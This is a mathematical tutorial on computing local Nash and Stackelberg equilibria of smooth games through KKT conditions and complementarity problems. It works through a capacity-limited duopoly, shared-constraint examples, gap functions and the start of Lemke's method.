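# Computing local equilibria of Nash and Stackelberg games with complementarity problems and mathematical programs

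## The two kinds of game and the conditions a local equilibrium satisfies

In the games treated here, each player chooses a number or a list of numbers, such as a quantity of goods or the path of a car, to minimise a cost that depends on every player's choice. A player who wants a large profit minimises its negative. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice. When the costs are smooth, meaning that they have derivatives, a computer can use the derivatives to search for an equilibrium.

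In a Nash game, all players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and responds. The order of play matters even in tiny games. *Smooth Game Theory*, a graduate text (Fridovich-Keil, 2024), describes two colleagues who each decide whether to work at home or in the office. Working at home has a cost of 2 whatever the other does. Working in the office has a cost of 1 if both come in, and 4 for someone who comes in alone. If they decide simultaneously, there are two equilibria: both at home, or both in the office. If one of them can commit first, that person chooses the office, the other follows, and each has a cost of 1.

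Both kinds of game began as models of a market with two sellers. Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model has two similar firms choosing quantities. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg let the stronger firm anticipate the weaker one's reaction (Salas, 2024, *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*). John Nash defined equilibrium for any number of players in 1950 and 1951. In 1952 Gérard Debreu allowed one player's choice to limit what another may choose. According to *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), Debreu meant the paper only as groundwork for the 1954 model of a whole economy he wrote with Kenneth Arrow. In 1965 J. Ben Rosen found conditions under which a constrained game has exactly one equilibrium. In the same decade Richard Cottle, George Dantzig and Carlton Lemke developed the complementarity problem, a single algebraic form that covers linear programs,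 quadratic programs and two-player matrix games. Stackelberg's model returned in the 1970s as bilevel programming, in which one optimisation problem has another among its constraints.

A market like Cournot's serves as the running example. Firm 1 makes q1 units of a good and firm 2 makes q2 units of the same good. Production is free, the price is 12 − q1 − q2, and firm 2 can make at most 3.5 units. The profits are:

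- firm 1: (12 − q1 − q2) · q1, with q1 ≥ 0
- firm 2: (12 − q1 − q2) · q2, with 0 ≤ q2 ≤ 3.5

In the Nash version the firms choose simultaneously. In the Stackelberg version firm 1 leads.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Suppose there are N players. Player i chooses xᵢ and pays the cost fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ stands for the choices of all the others. A combination x̄ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

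fᵢ(x̄ᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ) for every xᵢ open to player i.

Only one player moves at a time in this test. Two players who could both gain by moving together do not upset the equilibrium.

The paper on the solver *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* (2026) uses a now common notation that separates each player's private constraints from shared constraints that bind everyone, such as the rule that two vehicles must not collide. If the choices open to one player depend on what the others choose, the solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, an extension due to Debreu. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that this is not a game, because each player must know the others' choices to know which of their own are allowed. Facchinei and Kanzow consider this view too narrow. One of their replies is that often nobody is playing. In their telecommunications example, a single engineer computes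 the equilibrium of a game in which each telephone wire is a player, then sets the wires' transmission power to the equilibrium values.

In the Stackelberg game, the leader chooses x to minimize its cost F(x, y), and the follower then chooses y to minimize its cost f(x, y). Let R(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to x. A pair (x̄, ȳ) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if ȳ belongs to R(x̄) and no other x would give the leader a lower cost once the follower best responds. If the follower has several best responses, the definition also needs a rule for choosing among them. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses the worst one for the leader, while other work assumes the best.

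### Local equilibria

A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but only for small changes in each player's choice. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) defines it as a point where each player's choice has a neighbourhood that contains no better choice. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) extends this to constrained games, where each player's choice must be a local minimum of their own constrained problem with the others' choices held fixed.

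Local Nash equilibria and Nash equilibria can differ a lot. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize x⁴ − 2x² + x/2, and player 2 chooses y to minimize (y − x)², so player 2 does best by copying player 1. Player 1's objective has two local minima, one near x = 0.93 with a value of about −0.52 and one near x = −1.06 with a value of about −1.51. The point (0.93, 0.93) is a local Nash equilibrium because neither player gains from a small move, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because player 1 would gain by switching to x ≈ −1.06.

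The main reason to settle for a local equilibrium is computational. Confirming a Nash equilibrium requires comparing each player's cost with its value at every permitted alternative. When the costs are nonconvex (they may have several valleys), this means solving a global optimisation problem for every player, which Ratliff and colleagues regard as "generally intractable". Their tests for a local equilibrium use only the costs and their derivatives at a single point. They also offer a behavioural reason, which is that people with limited foresight look for improvements close to what they are already doing. This suits a driver adjusting a steering wheel better than a firm, which may well consider doubling its output. Fridovich-Keil reports that local Nash strategies have worked well for automated cars in complex traffic, though this does not guarantee that a given local solution is a good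 one.

There is even more reason to look for local solutions in Stackelberg games, because the leader's cost can have several local minima once it includes the follower's reaction, even if both original cost functions are simple. There are two ways to define a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, work without constraints. Near the equilibrium, they assume, the follower's response is a smooth function r(x), which the equation ∂f/∂y = 0 defines implicitly. The pair (x̄, ȳ) is a local Stackelberg equilibrium if ȳ is a local minimum for the follower and x̄ is a local minimum of F(x, r(x)). When x and y are single numbers, the leader's first-order condition is

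∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂y) · r′(x) = 0, with r′(x) = −(∂²f/∂y∂x) / (∂²f/∂y²).

The formula for r′ comes from differentiating the follower's equation along the response curve, and it requires ∂²f/∂y² to be nonzero. When x and y are lists of numbers, matrices of second derivatives replace the fractions. In a Nash game, the condition would be just ∂F/∂x = 0. A Stackelberg leader would therefore usually like to change x after the follower has moved, and only the commitment prevents it.

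When a follower reaches a limit, such as firm 2's capacity, its response can have a kink, where r′ does not exist. *Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games* (Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that avoids the derivative. It requires that no pair (x, y) near (x̄, ȳ) in which y is a valid response to x gives the leader a lower cost than (x̄, ȳ). The game in the paper has several followers, so a valid response is an equilibrium among them. The paper also assumes that each follower's cost is convex, so the question of whether to count a follower at a merely local minimum does not arise. The duopoly needs this broader definition because it has a capacity limit.

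### The KKT conditions

Calculus turns these definitions into equations. The gradient of a function f, written ∇f, is the list of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. At an unconstrained local minimum, the gradient is zero. With constraints, it can be nonzero if every direction that lowers the cost leads out of the permitted set.

Take one player's problem with the others' choices held still: minimise f(x) subject to equality constraints c(x) = 0 and inequality constraints h(x) ≥ 0. The Lagrangian combines the cost and the constraints in one function,

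L(x, λ, μ) = f(x) − λ · c(x) − μ · h(x).

The numbers in λ and μ are the multipliers, one for each constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, are then

- ∇ₓL(x, λ, μ) = 0
- c(x) = 0
- 0 ≤ h(x) ⊥ μ ≥ 0

The last line is a complementarity condition. For each inequality constraint, h and its multiplier are both nonnegative, and at least one of them is zero. The multiplier can therefore be positive only when the constraint is active (h = 0).

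Minimising (x − a)² subject to x ≥ 0 is a one-variable problem that illustrates every case. The Lagrangian is (x − a)² − μx, so the KKT conditions are 2(x − a) = μ and 0 ≤ x ⊥ μ ≥ 0.

| Value of a | Solution x | Multiplier μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a = −1, the constraint raises the minimum cost, and the multiplier is the rate at which that cost falls as the constraint is loosened. Loosening it to x ≥ −0.01 lowers the minimum cost from 1 to about 0.98, a rate of about 2 per unit. For a = 0, the constraint is active but does not raise the minimum cost. Strict complementarity, the assumption that exactly one of x and the multiplier is zero, holds for a = 1 and a = −1 but fails for a = 0, where both are zero and the point is called biactive. Fridovich-Keil assumes strict complementarity almost throughout, because algorithms need special care without it.

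In a Nash game, each player has their own Lagrangian and differentiates it only with respect to their own variables. If the constraints are well behaved, a local Nash equilibrium satisfies every player's KKT conditions at once, but a point that satisfies these conditions may not be an equilibrium. In the game with two valleys, for example, player 1's cost also has a local maximum near x = 0.13. The point (0.13, 0.13) satisfies both players' first-order conditions, although player 1 could lower their cost by moving in either direction. Second-order tests, which check curvature, are used to rule out such points.

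If a player's problem is convex, any point that satisfies its KKT conditions is a global minimum. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if its negative is convex. A player's problem is convex when the cost is convex in that player's own variables, the equality constraints are affine (linear plus a constant) and every function in h is concave. So if every player's problem is convex, a solution of the joint KKT conditions is a Nash equilibrium, or a generalized one if the players constrain each other. *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* describes the solution of the joint conditions as a generalized Nash equilibrium without qualification, which is too strong for nonconvex games, as the hilltop example shows.

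### When multipliers exist

Even a true minimum can fail the KKT conditions. The reason lies in how they come about. Near the minimum, the derivation replaces the permitted set by a linear approximation that uses only the gradients of the equality constraints and the active inequality constraints. If the directions allowed by the approximation match the directions in which one can really move, multipliers exist. A constraint qualification is a condition that makes sure of this. Three of them matter most:

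- The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) holds at a point if no gradient of an equality or active inequality constraint is a combination of the others, and none is zero. It also makes the multipliers unique.
- The Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ) holds if the equality gradients are linearly independent and there is a direction that leaves the equality constraints unchanged to first order while increasing every active h. It is weaker than LICQ. At a local minimum it allows many multipliers but keeps them bounded.
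- Slater's condition applies when the equality constraints are affine and the functions in h are concave. It holds if some permitted point makes every h strictly positive.

Slater's condition is often the easiest to use because one can check it without knowing the solution. Tang and Zhang use the dual form of MFCQ, which requires that the constraint gradients, weighted by admissible multipliers, sum to zero only if all those multipliers are zero. If every constraint is affine, as in the duopoly, multipliers exist at every local minimum without these conditions.

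Salas gives a very small example in which a solution can have no multiplier. A leader chooses x, and the follower then minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0, so the only feasible point, y = 0, is the solution. In the form above, the constraint is h(y) = −y² ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is x²y + μy². Its derivative in y is x² + 2μy, which equals x² at y = 0, so no multiplier can make it zero unless x is zero. All three qualifications fail because the gradient of h at y = 0 is zero, no direction increases h to first order, and no point makes h positive. The linear approximation of the constraint at y = 0 allows every y, while the constraint itself allows only y = 0.

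The failure comes from how the set is described. Writing the same restriction as y = 0 gives the condition x² − λ = 0, which the multiplier λ = x² satisfies. If the constraint is y² ≤ ε for a small positive ε, Slater's condition holds and the follower chooses y = −√ε, but the multiplier is x²/(2√ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. In a game, ε could be another player's decision. The follower's constraints would then satisfy the constraint qualification for every positive choice by that player and fail it at zero.

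## Writing a Nash game as a complementarity problem

Each player's KKT conditions contain the other players' choices, so one player's conditions cannot be solved alone. The combined system for all players has as many conditions as unknowns, and a numerical solver can search for a point that satisfies all the conditions.

### From Lagrangians to one system

Suppose player i minimises fᵢ(x) by choosing xᵢ, subject to cᵢ(x) = 0 and hᵢ(x) ≥ 0, where x lists everybody's choices. The procedure has four steps:

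1. Write each player's Lagrangian, Lᵢ = fᵢ(x) − λᵢ · cᵢ(x) − μᵢ · hᵢ(x).
2. Differentiate Lᵢ with respect to xᵢ only, and set the result to zero.
3. Add that player's constraints, cᵢ(x) = 0 and 0 ≤ hᵢ(x) ⊥ μᵢ ≥ 0.
4. Stack the conditions of all N players.

Step 2 makes this a game, because adding up the costs and differentiating the total with respect to all the variables would describe players who cooperate.

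The result is a mixed complementarity problem, or MCP, "mixed" because it contains both equations and complementarity conditions. Fridovich-Keil gives two standard forms. The first keeps the two kinds of condition apart:

G(z, μ) = 0 and 0 ≤ H(z, μ) ⊥ μ ≥ 0.

Here z contains the choices x and the equality multipliers λ, G contains the derivatives from step 2 and the equality constraints, and H contains the inequality constraints.

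The second form, which many solvers expect, has a single function Φ and a lower and an upper bound for every unknown. The task is to find w with ℓ ≤ w ≤ u such that, for every component j,

- Φⱼ(w) ≥ 0 if wⱼ is at its lower bound
- Φⱼ(w) = 0 if wⱼ is strictly between its bounds
- Φⱼ(w) ≤ 0 if wⱼ is at its upper bound.

To convert the first form into the second, let w = (x, λ, μ) and let Φ list the Lagrangian derivatives, the equality constraints and the inequality constraints, in that order. The choices x and the equality multipliers λ have bounds −∞ and +∞, so their components of Φ must be zero. The inequality multipliers μ have bounds 0 and +∞, which reproduces the complementarity conditions.

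If a choice has only simple limits, such as 0 ≤ q2 ≤ 3.5, the limits can go directly into ℓ and u, without multipliers. The matching component of Φ is then the player's marginal cost, the rate at which their cost changes as they increase the choice. At either limit, moving the choice back inside the range must not lower the cost.

Rutherford (2002), in *Mixed Complementarity Programming with GAMS*, lists familiar problems that fit this format. If there are no finite bounds, the problem is an ordinary system of equations. If every lower bound is zero and there are no upper bounds, it is a nonlinear complementarity problem, or a linear one if Φ is linear plus a constant. The KKT conditions of a single optimisation problem also fit.

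Kim and Ferris (2018) prove in *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* that solving the MCP is equivalent to solving the game when every player's problem is convex and a constraint qualification holds. Without convexity, some of the MCP's solutions may not be equilibria.

Kim and Ferris mainly wanted to spare modellers from deriving the conditions by hand, which is slow and error-prone and produces a system in which a reader can no longer tell which player controls which variable. In their extension of GAMS, a language for writing optimisation models, the modeller lists each player's cost, variables and constraints, and the software computes the derivatives and builds the MCP. They tested it on a published market model of five firms with nonlinear demand and costs, and it reproduced the known outputs, which lie between 36.9 and 43.7 units. Kim and Ferris write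 inequalities as g ≤ 0 with multipliers that are zero or negative, so their multipliers have the opposite sign to the ones used here.

### The duopoly solved

In the duopoly, each firm minimises the negative of its profit. Let μ1 and μ2 be the multipliers on q1 ≥ 0 and q2 ≥ 0, and let ν be the multiplier on firm 2's capacity limit, 3.5 − q2 ≥ 0. The Lagrangians are

L₁ = −(12 − q1 − q2) · q1 − μ1 · q1

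L₂ = −(12 − q1 − q2) · q2 − μ2 · q2 − ν · (3.5 − q2).

Differentiating L₁ by q1 and L₂ by q2, and adding the constraints, gives five conditions for five unknowns:

- 2q1 + q2 − 12 − μ1 = 0
- q1 + 2q2 − 12 − μ2 + ν = 0
- 0 ≤ q1 ⊥ μ1 ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ q2 ⊥ μ2 ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ 3.5 − q2 ⊥ ν ≥ 0

Each of the three complementarity conditions can hold in two ways, so there are eight cases to check. If q1 were zero, the first equation would require q2 to be at least 12, which is far above firm 2's capacity. So q1 is positive and μ1 = 0. If q2 were zero, the first equation would give q1 = 6. The capacity limit would be slack, so ν would be zero, and the second equation would give μ2 = −6, which violates μ2 ≥ 0. So q2 is positive and μ2 = 0.

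Only the capacity limit remains to be checked. With ν = 0, the two equations give q1 = q2 = 4, but firm 2 cannot produce 4. Firm 2 must therefore be at its limit, q2 = 3.5. The first equation then gives q1 = 4.25, and the second gives ν = 0.75. Both firms' problems are convex, so this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The price is 4.25, firm 1 earns about 18.06 and firm 2 earns about 14.88.

The second form is shorter. The unknowns are just q1 and q2, with bounds 0 ≤ q1 < ∞ and 0 ≤ q2 ≤ 3.5, and

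Φ(q1, q2) = (2q1 + q2 − 12, q1 + 2q2 − 12).

At (4.25, 3.5) this equals (0, −0.75). The first component is zero because q1 lies between its bounds. The second is negative because q2 is at its upper bound, and the absolute value of this component, 0.75, is the multiplier on that bound.

The multiplier of 0.75 is the rate at which firm 2's profit would rise with extra capacity if firm 1 kept producing 4.25. But if firm 2's capacity k rises a little above 3.5, the new equilibrium has q1 = (12 − k)/2, so firm 1 cuts its output by half a unit for every unit firm 2 adds. Firm 2's profit becomes k(12 − k)/2, which rises at a rate of 2.5 per unit at k = 3.5. A firm that used the multiplier to decide how much to pay for a new machine would therefore greatly undervalue the machine.

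Checking every case quickly becomes impractical, since 30 complementarity conditions already give more than a billion cases. Solvers avoid this enumeration by using the derivatives of Φ.

This duopoly can also be solved as a single optimisation problem. Minimising q1² + q1q2 + q2² − 12(q1 + q2) within the same bounds leads to the same conditions, because the function's two derivatives are the two components of Φ. Such a function exists because a change in q2 affects firm 1's marginal cost exactly as much as a change in q1 affects firm 2's. Where a model can be written directly as an optimisation problem, Rutherford recommends solving it that way, which is usually faster and more reliable. A small change to a model can rule this out. In Rutherford's model of goods shipped between cities, a fixed tax per unit adds to the transport cost, but with a percentage tax no single optimisation problem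 describes the equilibrium. The MCP can still include the percentage tax, with a change to only one family of conditions.

### Matrix games

When each player has a finite list of actions, there is nothing to differentiate until the players are allowed to randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. In a two-player game, let x₁ and x₂ be the players' mixed strategies, and let M₁ and M₂ be tables of their costs, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. Player 1's expected cost is x₁ᵀM₁x₂. The constraints are that the probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Fridovich-Keil derives the conditions

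- M₁x₂ − λ₁**1** − μ₁ = 0 and M₂ᵀx₁ − λ₂**1** − μ₂ = 0
- the entries of x₁ sum to 1, and so do those of x₂
- 0 ≤ x₁ ⊥ μ₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ x₂ ⊥ μ₂ ≥ 0

where **1** is a list of ones. The number λ₁ is player 1's expected cost in equilibrium, and μ₁ lists how much more than that each action would cost. The complementarity condition therefore allows a positive probability only for the cheapest actions.

Apart from the ⊥ conditions, the system above is linear in the unknowns, so it is a linear complementarity problem (LCP). The standard form of an LCP is 0 ≤ z ⊥ Mz + m ≥ 0, for a given matrix M and vector m. Strictly, the system is a mixed LCP, because the two sum constraints are equations whose multipliers may have either sign.

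In the example of the two colleagues, staying at home costs 2, and going to the office costs 1 if the other person is there and 4 if not. The solutions of the LCP include the two equilibria already described. When both stay at home, λ = 2 for each player and going to the office would cost 2 more. When both go to the office, λ = 1 for each player and staying at home would cost 1 more. In a third solution, each colleague stays at home with probability 1/3. If the other person stays at home with probability p, going to the office has an expected cost of 4p + (1 − p), which equals 2 when p = 1/3, so both choices have the same expected cost.

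In the third solution, player 1's costs determine player 2's probabilities, because those probabilities must leave player 1 indifferent. Fridovich-Keil shows the same effect in rock-paper-scissors, where a small change to one of player 1's costs changes player 2's equilibrium strategy but not player 1's.

With three or more players, each expected cost involves products of the other players' probabilities, so the complementarity problem is nonlinear. Rutherford gives an MCP for that case. Games with quadratic costs and affine constraints, such as the duopoly, lead to linear complementarity problems for any number of players.

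### Variational inequalities

The same conditions can be written without multipliers. Let Φ(x) now list every player's gradient with respect to their own choice, (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇_N f_N(x)), and let K be the set of permitted combinations. The variational inequality, or VI, is to find x̄ in K such that

Φ(x̄) · (x − x̄) ≥ 0 for every x in K.

If each player has a fixed, closed, convex set of choices and a differentiable cost that is convex in their own choice, the solutions of the VI are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the duopoly, Φ(4.25, 3.5) = (0, −0.75), so the left-hand side of the VI is −0.75 · (q2 − 3.5), which is never negative because q2 cannot exceed 3.5. An MCP in the bounds form is a VI whose set K is a box. For other sets, writing out the KKT conditions of the VI reintroduces the multipliers and gives an MCP.

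Mathematicians have studied VIs for decades, and the equivalence lets us apply their results on existence, uniqueness and convergence to games. The equivalence no longer holds when one player's choices restrict another's. The set on the right then depends on the candidate solution, K = K(x̄), and the problem is a quasi-variational inequality (QVI). In 2007, Facchinei and Kanzow judged the theory of QVIs to be far less advanced than that of VIs.

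Kim and Ferris solve a small game of this type. Player 1 minimises x² + (8/3)xy − (100/3)x subject to x + y ≤ 15, and player 2 minimises y² + (5/4)xy − 22.5y subject to x + y ≤ 20, with x and y both between 0 and 11. They compute the equilibrium (10, 5). Each player has a separate constraint and a separate multiplier, so the four-step procedure applies unchanged. The equilibrium is biactive because player 1's constraint holds with equality but its multiplier is zero, since player 1 would choose x = 10 against y = 5 even without the constraint.

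### Shared constraints

A harder case arises when the same constraint appears in several players' problems. Facchinei and Kanzow illustrate it with a game in which

- player 1 chooses x to minimise (x − 1)²
- player 2 chooses y to minimise (y − 1/2)²
- both must respect x + y ≤ 1.

One can think of two users of a channel with a capacity of 1, who would like 1 and 1/2 of it. Give each player their own multiplier on the constraint. The conditions are

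- 2(x − 1) + μ1 = 0
- 2(y − 1/2) + μ2 = 0
- 0 ≤ 1 − x − y ⊥ μ1 ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ 1 − x − y ⊥ μ2 ≥ 0

If the constraint were slack, both multipliers would be zero and the players would choose x = 1 and y = 1/2, which violates the constraint, so x + y = 1. Setting x = a and y = 1 − a gives μ1 = 2 − 2a and μ2 = 2a − 1. Both are nonnegative when a is between 1/2 and 1, so every point (a, 1 − a) in that range is an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by taking less and the constraint prevents either from taking more.

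The system has four unknowns but only three different equations, because its last two lines both become x + y = 1 once the constraint is active. Facchinei and Kanzow show that an equilibrium at which two players share an active constraint is never isolated, even if every player's constraints satisfy LICQ and strict complementarity holds. Newton-type methods solve a linear approximation of the system at each step, and at such an equilibrium the matrix of that approximation has two identical rows.

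The usual remedy is to give both players the same multiplier, μ1 = μ2 = μ, which leaves three equations in three unknowns. Setting 2 − 2a equal to 2a − 1 gives a = 3/4, so the solution is (3/4, 1/4) with μ = 1/2. This is the game's only variational equilibrium. Variational equilibria are so named because, when the shared set X and the costs are convex, they are the solutions of the variational inequality on X. Every such solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but most generalized Nash equilibria do not solve the variational inequality.

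Fridovich-Keil uses a single multiplier from the start because separate ones would leave the system underdetermined. The resulting conditions are not necessary at every generalized Nash equilibrium that satisfies a constraint qualification, although Fridovich-Keil treats them as if they were. The channel game has an equilibrium at (0.6, 0.4), which satisfies a constraint qualification because the constraint is affine. The only multipliers at this point are 0.8 and 0.2, so a solver that uses a single multiplier cannot find it.

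The choice between separate multipliers and a common one matters only if the shared constraint is active. Kim and Ferris give the example of N users of a channel of capacity 1, each of whom values a flow xᵢ at xᵢ times the capacity left over. In equilibrium each sends 1/(N + 1), so some capacity remains unused, every multiplier is zero, and both versions of the MCP give the same answer. The answers can differ in their model of three firms polluting one river. Their software uses separate multipliers by default and a common one on request.

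### When a single multiplier is justified

A common multiplier is best justified when the players face a common price. Pang (2019), in *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions*, treats the multiplier as the choice of an additional "market player". In the channel game, this player charges p per unit of capacity and picks p ≥ 0 to maximise p · (x + y − 1). The price is zero if there is spare capacity, and it can be positive at equilibrium only if demand equals capacity. The users' problems no longer include the shared constraint. At p = 1/2, player 1 minimises (x − 1)² + x/2 and chooses 3/4, while player 2 minimises (y − 1/2)² + y/2 and chooses 1/4.

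Trade leads to the same point, (3/4, 1/4). At (0.6, 0.4), a little more capacity is worth 0.8 per unit to player 1 but only 0.2 per unit to player 2, so player 2 could sell some to player 1 at a price in between. At (3/4, 1/4), both value it at 0.5 per unit and have no reason to trade. We can therefore expect something like the variational equilibrium when a regulator sells pollution permits or a network operator charges for traffic, but this argument does not apply to two drivers approaching a junction, who have no such market.

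Researchers often recommend the variational equilibrium on other grounds. Facchinei and Kanzow call it "more socially stable", and Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *Local Generalized Nash Equilibria with Nonconvex Coupling Constraints*, report that others describe it as fair or economically meaningful. But the equilibrium they describe depends on the units in which costs are measured. Facchinei and Kanzow double player 2's cost in the channel game, which changes neither the players' behaviour nor the set of equilibria, but moves the variational equilibrium to (2/3, 1/3).

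Rosen's original 1965 definition allowed for this by giving each player a positive weight. If player 2's cost has weight r, the selected point is a = (2 + r)/(2 + 2r). Varying r gives every equilibrium except the two endpoints. Choosing equal multipliers therefore means judging that one unit of cost matters equally for every player. That is reasonable when costs are in money, but it needs a separate argument when one cost measures a driver's discomfort and another a pedestrian's delay.

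Sharing one multiplier also does not guarantee a unique solution. Scarabaggio and colleagues study nonconvex shared constraints. In their first example, two players minimise x₁² and x₂² respectively, subject to x₁² + x₂² ≥ 1. Every point on the unit circle is an equilibrium with a common multiplier of 1, so the solutions form a continuous curve even though there are as many equations as unknowns.

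If the centre of the circle moves to (1/4, 1/4), only two points with equal multipliers remain, at x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.957 and x₁ = x₂ ≈ −0.457. The first is only a local equilibrium, because either player could lower their cost from about 0.92 to 0.21 by jumping across the forbidden disc to −0.457. Collision avoidance creates the same geometry, since a car can pass an obstacle on either side.

### When one player is responsible

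A constraint that involves several players' choices need not bind every one of those players. Fridovich-Keil gives the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. In some American states, the driver alone is legally responsible for avoiding a collision, so the collision constraint belongs only in the driver's problem. A greedy pedestrian could then walk straight out and force the car to stop.

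If only one player must respect the constraint, the constraint and its multiplier appear only in that player's Lagrangian. When only player 2 must respect x + y ≤ 1, player 1 takes 1 and player 2 gets 0. When only player 1 must respect it, player 2 takes 1/2 and player 1 gets the remaining 1/2. These outcomes are the two endpoints of the original set of equilibria, where one of the multipliers is zero.

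| Who must respect x + y ≤ 1 | Equilibria (x, y) | Multipliers μ1, μ2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, separate multipliers | (a, 1 − a), 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 1 | 2 − 2a, 2a − 1 | (1 − a)² | (a − 1/2)² |
| Both, one multiplier | (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Player 1 only | (1/2, 1/2) | 1, none | 1/4 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | (1, 0) | none, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Assigning responsibility for the constraint makes the system determined without relying on prices or fairness, and it suits situations with a clear right of way. However, the responsible player may be left with no permitted choice. Suppose only player 2 is responsible, y cannot be negative, and player 1 would like x = 2. Player 1 then chooses x = 2, so no permitted y satisfies the constraint and the game has no equilibrium. If both players were responsible, (1, 0) would be an equilibrium.

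### Minimising a gap function

The main alternative to stacking KKT conditions is to measure how much the players could gain by changing their choices, and to drive that amount to zero. Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced the measure in 1955 to improve on Nash's existence theorem. For a current combination x and an alternative z, the Nikaido-Isoda function is

Ψ(x, z) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − fᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ)].

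Each term of Ψ(x, z) is the reduction in player i's objective from switching to zᵢ while the others stay put. The gap V(x) is the largest value of Ψ(x, z) over all permitted alternatives z. It cannot be negative at a permitted point, because the players can always stay where they are, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria. To find an equilibrium, we can therefore minimise V and check that the minimum is zero.

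In the duopoly at (4, 3.5), firm 1 earns 18 and could earn 18.0625 by producing 4.25, while firm 2 cannot earn more by changing its output, so the gap is 0.0625. The gap is zero at (4.25, 3.5).

With a shared constraint, the gap V has two versions, corresponding to the two ways of assigning multipliers. If each player's alternative only has to be feasible against the others' current choices, V is zero at every generalized Nash equilibrium. If the alternatives also have to be feasible together, V is zero only at the variational equilibria, under the usual convexity assumptions. At (0.6, 0.4) in the channel game, the first version gives 0 and the second gives 0.045.

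Minimising V is difficult because each evaluation requires solving an optimisation problem, V often has kinks, and a search can stop at a local minimum where V is still positive. A standard way to remove the kinks is to subtract (γ/2)‖x − z‖² from Ψ, with γ > 0, before maximising over z. Facchinei and Kanzow explain that if the costs and the shared set are convex, the maximising z is then unique, the gap is differentiable whenever the costs are, and its zeros are still the variational equilibria. The difference between two such gaps with different values of γ can be minimised without constraints.

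The regularisation is less reliable when costs are not convex. *D.C. programming approach to generalized Nash equilibrium with quadratic objective functions* (Gompil, Sagaarenchen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nonconvex quadratic costs, with a penalty large enough to make the inner maximisation concave. The paper then writes the gap as a difference of two convex functions, for which specialised local and global search methods exist. A zero gap no longer guarantees an equilibrium, although the paper states that it does. If each player chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise −x², and γ = 3, then moving from 0 to z lowers the player's cost by z² but incurs a penalty of 1.5z². The regularised gap at 0 is therefore zero, even though 0 is every player's worst choice. In such games, a zero regularised gap shows only that the first-order conditions hold, which the MCP with a single multiplier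 would also show.

The original gap, without the penalty, does not have this defect. It needs neither derivatives nor convexity, although with nonconvex costs each evaluation requires finding a global optimum for every player. Minimising it makes most sense when costs have kinks, or when there are few players and each player's best response has a formula. For smooth games with many constraints, the MCP is usually more practical, and the gap can still be used to check the result. If players' choices do not restrict one another, evaluating the gap requires solving each player's problem once with the others held fixed, and no player can gain more than the resulting total by changing only its own choice.

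## Solving the complementarity problem

Perhaps the most natural way to look for an equilibrium is to have the players take turns, each choosing a best response to the others' latest choices, until nobody wants to change. This method doesn't need a complementarity problem, and it works in the duopoly. If firm 2 starts with no output, firm 1 chooses 6, firm 2 responds with 3, firm 1 cuts back to 4.5, firm 2 goes to its limit of 3.5, and firm 1 settles on 4.25, which gives the equilibrium.

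In other games, the players' best responses cycle. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and player 2 chooses y to minimise (x + y)². Player 1's best response is x = y, and player 2's is y = −x. From x = 1, player 2 moves to −1, player 1 moves to −1, player 2 moves to 1, player 1 moves to 1, and the cycle repeats. They never reach the only equilibrium, (0, 0). *A sequential linear complementarity problem method for generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Diao, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives a game in which player 1 minimises x²/2 + xy and player 2 minimises y²/2 + 2xy. The only equilibrium is again (0, 0), but each round of best responses doubles both choices.

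*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems – Recent Advances and Challenges* (Fischer, Herrich and Schönefeld, 2014) describes turn-taking as a heuristic because its convergence is hard to prove. The survey's main guarantee is for potential games, such as the duopoly, in which a single function falls whenever a player lowers their own cost. Even for these games, the proof is for a modified method that penalises large moves.

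In both of the games where turn-taking fails, the joint first-order conditions are two linear equations, and solving them gives (0, 0) directly. The solvers below all work on the joint conditions and differ mainly in how they handle the complementarity conditions.

### Lemke's method

In a linear complementarity problem, 0 ≤ z ⊥ Mz + m ≥ 0, each entry of z and the matching entry of Mz + m must be nonnegative, and at least one of them must be zero. Lemke's method finds which one is zero in each pair by pivoting, the operation that the simplex method uses for linear programs.

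1. Set z = 0 and add an artificial variable t to every entry of Mz + m. Start with t large enough to make all these entries nonnegative, then lower it until one of them reaches zero.
2. Let the partner of that entry rise from zero. Adjust t and the other positive variables so that the equations still hold, until another variable reaches zero.
3. Let the partner of that variable rise next, and continue in the same way.
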